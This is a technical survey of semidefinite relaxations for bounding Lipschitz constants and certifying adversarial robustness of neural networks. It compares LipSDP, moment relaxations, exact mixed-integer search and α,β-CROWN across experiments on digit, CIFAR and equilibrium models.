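Semidefinite programming is still widely used. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls it a leading efficient method for training networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant and for verifying such bounds. Much of this work builds on LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that LipSDP describes activation functions by quadratic constraints on their slopes. If the slope is between 0 and 1, then δy(δz −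 δy) ≥ 0, where δz and δy are the differences in a neuron's pre-activation and output between two inputs. LipSDP combines these inequalities, with nonnegative weights, to prove that the squared change in the network's output is at most L² times the squared change in its input. The proof is an order-one certificate whose variables are the differences.

LipSDP uses the Euclidean norm, so to bound the effect of changing every pixel by up to ε, we must multiply its constant by the square root of the number of inputs (28 for the digit images). *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that the matrix in LipSDP grows with depth, while the memory needed by ECLipsE, a layer-by-layer variant, does not. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adds a separate slope range for each neuron, based on the input region. Its bounds approach the exact size of the gradient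 when the region is small enough.

Exact methods have also become more general. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) computes the constant for any continuous piecewise linear network and any p-norm. The constant equals the largest matrix norm among the network's linear pieces, so the calculation avoids the kinks, where the polynomial problem can overestimate. The algorithm repeatedly splits the input set and discards regions that can't contain the maximum. It takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping it early still gives valid lower and upper bounds. Splittgerber recommends exact methods for small models and for benchmarking. On small networks, they could replace the sampled lower bounds used by Latorre et al. and Chen et al.

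Complexity results limit what any fast method can guarantee. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in every p-norm, even with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, approximating it within any factor is NP-hard, because any such approximation would determine whether the constant is zero. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that the problem remains hard when the network computes a convex function.

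Latorre and colleagues point out that, for networks with one hidden layer, Shor's relaxation is always within a constant factor of the maximum of their polynomial problem. Unless P = NP, no relaxation of fixed order can stay within a constant factor of the true Lipschitz constant for all networks with two hidden layers.

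## Experiments on output bounds and robustness

On similar digit networks, order-one bounds on the margin certified more images than HR-2's Lipschitz bounds, but they took more than five hours per image in the tests by Maleki and colleagues. The experiments below test whether other relaxations can give tight bounds with less computation. The evidence for order two comes from small random networks, while the tests on trained classifiers use order one or a weaker relaxation.

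### Output sets of random networks

A network with two outputs maps its input box to a region of the plane. To enclose this region, a verifier chooses several directions c and computes an upper bound on c·y for each, where y is the output vector. Each bound defines a half-plane that contains every output, and the intersection of these half-planes is a polygon around the region. The polygon is always convex, so even exact bounds can't reproduce a dent in the region.

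In the two-neuron network, the region is the triangle with y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, which has area 2. Order one gives the exact bounds 0 and 2 for each output separately, but an upper bound of 2.414 for the sum. The resulting polygon has area 2.74, which is 37% too large.

Newton and Papachristodoulou computed such polygons for networks with random Gaussian weights. They used CS-TSSOS to build the semidefinite programs and MOSEK to solve them, on a four-core machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. They compared their method with a dense version of it and with DeepSDP, an earlier verifier based on quadratic constraints. In the timing tests, they enlarged each network until the solver took more than 1,000 seconds.

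Their "order" refers to the multipliers in the certificate. Their order-zero multipliers are constants and their second-order multipliers are quadratic polynomials, which correspond here to relaxation orders one and two, respectively. In the paper's example of a three-layer network, they call the constant case relaxation order zero, although the paper's general definition would make it order one.

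Newton and Papachristodoulou report that the sparse method is as accurate as DeepSDP at order one. This agrees with the theory if both methods use the same constraints, because DeepSDP also uses constant multipliers and layer cliques lose no accuracy at order one. The sparse method's only possible advantage at this order is therefore speed. With two ReLU neurons per layer, it handled much deeper networks than DeepSDP within the time limit. With eight per layer, DeepSDP did well on shallow networks but slowed down more than the sparse method as layers were added. For 100-layer ReLU networks, the dense version exceeded the time limit beyond two neurons per layer.

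At order two, the results depend strongly on width. With two neurons per layer, the sparse program still scaled better than the dense version, though worse than DeepSDP. With eight ReLU neurons per layer, the sparse program scaled poorly, as expected from the clique sizes.

The accuracy test used a network with two inputs, two outputs and eight layers of eight ReLU neurons, with an input range of 5 to 15. The order-two polygon was nearly optimal, while DeepSDP's was clearly larger but took less time to compute. Newton and Papachristodoulou plot this result but do not give the size of the remaining gap to the optimum.

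The choice of inputs makes this test easier than it first appears. A first-layer neuron can switch only if the line where its pre-activation is zero crosses the input box. A box from 5 to 15 in both coordinates spans 53 degrees as seen from the origin. If the bias is small and the two weights come from the same Gaussian distribution centered at zero, the line is equally likely to have any direction, so it crosses the box with probability 53/180, or about 30%. If the box were centered at zero, nearly every first-layer neuron could switch.

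For smooth activation functions, the tests used a sigmoid network with ten layers of 50 neurons and a tanh network with twelve layers of five. The sparse method gave tight bounds on both and improved greatly on interval arithmetic. But the sigmoid network's output was almost the same for every input, so the test shows that the relaxation can detect a nearly constant output but doesn't show that it can locate a decision boundary. The full order-two relaxation was probably too large to solve for that network, because a clique of two 50-neuron layers has 4.6 million pseudo-moments.

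None of these networks had been trained, and Newton and Papachristodoulou leave tests on real networks to future work. They also report no times for an exact solver. A mixed-integer program, which represents each neuron's on/off state by a binary variable, would need at most 64 such variables for the eight-layer network. Timing it would show whether order two is any faster than computing the exact bound.

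### Binarized digit classifiers

Yang and colleagues used the order-one relaxation, tightened with redundant constraints, to test two trained binarized digit classifiers. Each network has 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons, and classifies more than 95% of test images correctly. About 34% of the weights are zero in one network and 19% in the other.

They tried to certify the first 100 test images with a linear program, the tightened relaxation and an exact mixed-integer search. The search, run in the commercial solver Gurobi with a limit of 600 seconds per image, looks for an input with a margin of zero or less and proves robustness if none exists. The table gives the largest allowed pixel change in gray levels, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the number of images certified as robust. The times are averages over the images that the tightened relaxation certified, counting each timeout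 as 600 seconds.

| Zero weights | Pixel change | Linear program | Order one | Exact search | Order-one time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 3.6 s | 0.04 s |
| 34% | 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 94 | 6.5 s | 0.06 s |
| 34% | 1.0 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 8.2 s | 1.4 s |
| 34% | 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 27 s | 192 s |
| 19% | 0.25 | 14 | 59 | 95 | 11 s | 0.7 s |
| 19% | 0.5 | 0 | 23 | 63 | 24 s | 13 s |
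| 19% | 0.75 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 52 s | 187 s |

The relaxation certifies many more images than the linear program, and its advantage is larger on the network with fewer zero weights. The exact search certifies the most images in every row. It also proves that between 3 and 20 images are not robust.

These perturbations are very small. One gray level is about 0.004 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, while the perturbations for the ReLU digit networks were 0.1, about 25 times as large. An ordinary image file stores whole gray levels, so a box with a radius below one gray level contains no other image that such a file could represent. The proofs at those radii concern continuous inputs, such as sensor readings before rounding.

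Even a small change to the image can switch many binarized neurons because each first-layer neuron sums hundreds of pixels. With 34% of its weights equal to zero, a neuron has about 515 inputs. One gray level is 1/127.5 on the networks' scale from −1 to 1, so changing every input by one level can shift the sum by 515/127.5, or about 4. Any neuron whose sum is within 4 of its threshold might then change sign, and the exact search may have to try both signs.

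Averages over all images make the relaxation look faster than it is, because they include runs that ended with a negative bound and were therefore inconclusive. For perturbations of one gray level on the network with 34% zero weights, the relaxation took an average of 10.8 seconds per image and the exact search took 252 seconds. On the 21 images that the relaxation certified, however, the exact search was about six times as fast.

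The relaxation outperformed the exact search on a few hard images. At 1.5 gray levels, the exact search was faster on four of the six images that the relaxation certified. On another, it took 519 seconds, compared with 18 for the relaxation. It ran out of time on the last, which the relaxation certified in 71 seconds. At 1.75 gray levels, the relaxation certified two images in about 40 seconds each, and the exact search decided neither within ten minutes.

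To measure tightness, Yang and colleagues sampled 10,000 inputs in each box and recorded the lowest margin. On the network with 34% zero weights, the relaxation closed 21% to 53% of the gap between the linear program's bound and this sampled minimum, with the largest improvement at the largest radius. The true minimum may be lower than the sampled one, in which case the relaxation closed a larger share of the true gap.

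Yang and colleagues suggest using the semidefinite bound inside the exact search, which currently uses linear programs to rule out groups of sign patterns. A tighter bound would rule out more patterns at once. But the semidefinite program took roughly 330 to 1,700 times as long as the linear program in these tests, so each use would have to replace hundreds of linear programs or more to save time. A solver might use it for only a few large groups of patterns.

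### Euclidean attacks

The comparison changes if the total perturbation is bounded in the Euclidean norm. The exact search must then handle a quadratic constraint as well as the binary variables. The order-one relaxation already handles quadratic constraints, so the Euclidean ball adds only one linear condition on the pseudo-moments. The table gives the radius in the units of Yang and colleagues. The times are again averages over the images that the relaxation certified.

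| Zero weights | Radius | Order one | Exact search | Order-one time | Exact time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10 | 70 | 93 | 5.0 s | 5.8 s |
| 34% | 20 | 36 | 30 | 15 s | 278 s |
| 34% | 30 | 13 | 6 | 18 s | 467 s |
| 19% | 5 | 81 | 96 | 8.5 s | 1.2 s |
| 19% | 10 | 46 | 58 | 15 s | 106 s |
| 19% | 15 | 27 | 23 | 37 s | 294 s |

At the larger radii, the relaxation certifies more images than the time-limited search. The search could overtake it again with more time, because the relaxation's bound is fixed and the search is exact. At radius 20 on the network with 34% zero weights, the relaxation certified 36 images. The search ran out of time on 9 of those but certified 3 that the relaxation missed, so running both methods would certify 39.

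### Larger binarized networks

A test on color images shows more clearly how the methods complement each other. The network has 3,072 inputs and hidden layers of 5,000 and 800 neurons, and 56% of its weights are zero. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low, at 47.7%, and it classified 22 of the first 40 test images correctly. Yang and colleagues allowed each method one hour per image and again used a perturbation of less than one gray level.

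The relaxation certified four images, taking 345 to 1,180 seconds each. The exact search certified only one of these, in 9 seconds, and ran out of time on the other three, but it found adversarial examples for 12 other images, ten of them in under two seconds. Together, the two methods decided 16 of the 22 images. A verifier could therefore run the exact search briefly to find the easy adversarial examples, then try the relaxation on the remaining images.

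Yang and colleagues also computed bounds for random instances with up to 3,000 inputs and 3,000 hidden neurons. The redundant constraints helped most with dense weights. For 500 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, these constraints raised the order-one bound from −78.1 to −16.0, and the program took 1,255 seconds on a server with 756 gigabytes of memory.

They helped much less when each neuron had only two nonzero weights. For 3,000 inputs and hidden layers of 2,000 and 1,000 neurons, the bound rose only from −996.7 to −982.1. The linear program gave −999.97, almost exactly −1 per neuron in the last hidden layer. This is roughly what we would expect if the relaxation let every neuron take its worst sign independently. All of these lower bounds are negative, so they are useful for comparing the relaxations but don't certify anything.

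The exact baseline in these tests is a general-purpose solver. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard built a satisfiability solver for binarized networks, which Yang and colleagues describe as significantly faster on large networks. Yang and colleagues point out that such specialized solvers either can't handle continuous inputs or can only handle bounds on how much each pixel changes. A direct comparison would still be possible on rounded inputs with such bounds, but their paper doesn't include one.

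### Equilibrium models

The same ReLU encoding applies to deep equilibrium models, which replace the stack of layers by an equation. For an input x, the vector z of neuron outputs solves

z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b).

We can encode each neuron with the usual three constraints, using the corresponding entry of v = Wz + Ux + b as its pre-activation. But any neuron can feed into any other, so a dense W puts all the neurons in one clique. Interval arithmetic also has no first hidden layer to start from, because the range of each neuron depends on the ranges of the others.

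In a monotone model, W satisfies uᵀ(I − W)u ≥ m‖u‖² for some m > 0 and every vector u, where I is the identity matrix and ‖u‖ is the Euclidean length of u. This ensures that the equation has exactly one solution. It also provides the missing bounds. Adding the ReLU equations zᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ) = 0 over all neurons gives

zᵀ(I − W)z = zᵀ(Ux + b).

The left side is at least m‖z‖², and the right side is at most ‖z‖·‖Ux + b‖, so ‖z‖ ≤ ‖Ux + b‖/m. For example, the single neuron z = ReLU(z/2 + x) has m = 1/2, so the bound is |z| ≤ 2|x|. For positive x the solution is z = 2x, which attains the bound.

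The same argument bounds the effect of a perturbation. Let δz and δv be the changes in the outputs and pre-activations caused by an input change δx. Each neuron satisfies the slope inequality used by LipSDP, δzᵢ(δvᵢ − δzᵢ) ≥ 0. Adding these inequalities gives m‖δz‖² ≤ δzᵀUδx, so ‖δz‖ ≤ ‖U‖·‖δx‖/m, where ‖U‖ is the largest factor by which U can stretch a vector. A semidefinite relaxation can improve on this bound by using the individual neuron constraints instead of only their sum.

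Tong Chen, Jean-Bernard Lasserre, Victor Magron and Edouard Pauwels studied this class in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021). Yang and colleagues cite this paper among work that uses sparse semidefinite hierarchies to certify robustness.

### One program for many classes

Boyer and colleagues tested their single order-one program, which covers all rival classes, on a machine with 64 processor cores. Two of their networks classify digits and have nine layers each, one with 100 neurons per layer (ε = 0.026) and the other with 200 (ε = 0.015). Another network classifies CIFAR-100 images (ε = 0.001).

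The two methods used for comparison solve a separate program for each rival class. Both split the matrix by layers, and one also adds 10% of the available products of known bounds as constraints. The combined program can include more of these constraints, from 60% to all of them. The table gives the number of correctly classified images each method certified and its average time per image.

| Network | Combined program | One per rival, no products | One per rival, 10% of products |
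|---|---|---|---|
| Nine layers of 100 | 25 of 96 (5,896 s) | 41 of 96 (559 s) | 41 of 96 (3,699 s) |
| Nine layers of 200 | 71 of 100 (5,054 s) | 56 of 100 (906 s) | 56 of 100 (12,184 s) |
| CIFAR-100 network | 121 of 139 (2,091 s) | 72,136 s for one image | 92,776 s for one image |

The benefit is clearest with 100 classes, where the combined program cut the time from about 20 hours to 35 minutes. With ten classes, the results are mixed. On the narrower digit network, the combined program took ten times as long as the simplest method and certified 16 fewer images, even though it included all the product constraints. Boyer and colleagues attribute some of the loss to eliminating always-active neurons by substitution, which replaces some exact ReLU equations with inequalities.

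The total time for the separate programs should grow about linearly with the number of classes, because there is one program for each rival class. Boyer and colleagues describe the growth for one of these methods as exponential, but their main comparison changes the network as well as the number of classes. They also trained networks with 5, 20, 50 and 67 classes on a mix of digits, letters and clothing. As the number of classes grew, the combined program's time stayed stable, while the separate programs took much longer.

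The certification rates don't describe typical test performance. The digit images come from the training set, and the CIFAR-100 network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly. The 121 certified images are 87% of those it classified correctly, but only 12% of the total.

### Comparison with branch and bound

α,β-CROWN is a verifier that combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, the repeated splitting of neurons into on and off cases. The method is complete, which means that it would eventually decide every image given enough time and memory. Boyer and colleagues use it to compute the neuron ranges for their semidefinite programs, but they don't report how many images it certifies by itself.

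Maleki and colleagues compare α,β-CROWN with a relaxation that uses small second-order cone constraints and is weaker than the order-one moment relaxation. Their digit network is convolutional and has about 4,800 ReLU neurons, and their CIFAR-10 network has about 20,000. They tested 300 digit images and 200 CIFAR-10 images, and gave α,β-CROWN 120 seconds for each property. The table shows some of the results, with accuracies as percentages of the test images. CROWN-IBP and IBP are training methods that make networks easier to certify. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the accuracy that any verifier can certify.

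| Data and training | ε | Second-order cones | α,β-CROWN | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CROWN-IBP | 0.1 | 94.33 | 93.67 | 94.67 |
| Digits, IBP | 0.3 | 71.67 | 70.33 | 78.33 |
| CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP | 1/255 | 50.00 | 49.00 | 51.00 |
| CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 39.50 | 39.50 | 39.50 |

The relaxation and α,β-CROWN are almost equally accurate. Over all the reported digit tests at ε = 0.1 and 0.3, the relaxation leads by an average of 0.9 percentage points, or fewer than three images out of 300. On CIFAR-10, it leads by 0.5 points, or one image out of 200. On digits, the relaxation took an average of 43 seconds, similar to α,β-CROWN's 40. On CIFAR-10, it averaged about 305 seconds, compared with 120 for α,β-CROWN.

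A tighter relaxation can help little on these networks. For the CIFAR-10 network in the last row, both verifiers certify every image on which the attack fails, so no method could certify more. Maleki and colleagues note that training for certification can reduce how many neurons switch, which favors branch and bound. A network not trained for certification would better test whether semidefinite constraints are useful.

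A larger perturbation makes more neurons switch. Maleki and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks for ε = 0.1 and tested them at ε = 0.15, where α,β-CROWN ran out of memory. The relaxation finished but certified only 8.0% and 7.3% of the images, while the attack failed on 32% and 34%. The computer had 12 GB of graphics memory and about 15 GB of system memory, so α,β-CROWN might have finished on a larger machine.

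The full order-two relaxation is far too large to solve for networks of this size. The CIFAR-10 network has about 20,000 neurons and 3,072 inputs, which gives more than 23,000 variables, so its dense order-two moment matrix would have about 270 million rows. By comparison, Newton and Papachristodoulou's accuracy test for order two used 64 neurons.

A fair comparison would therefore need to start with smaller networks or add order-two conditions only to selected groups of neurons. It would use the same trained network, images and neuron ranges for every method, and report how many images each certifies within the same time limit. The most informative images would be those that α,β-CROWN leaves undecided. None of these four papers tests an order-two relaxation on these images.
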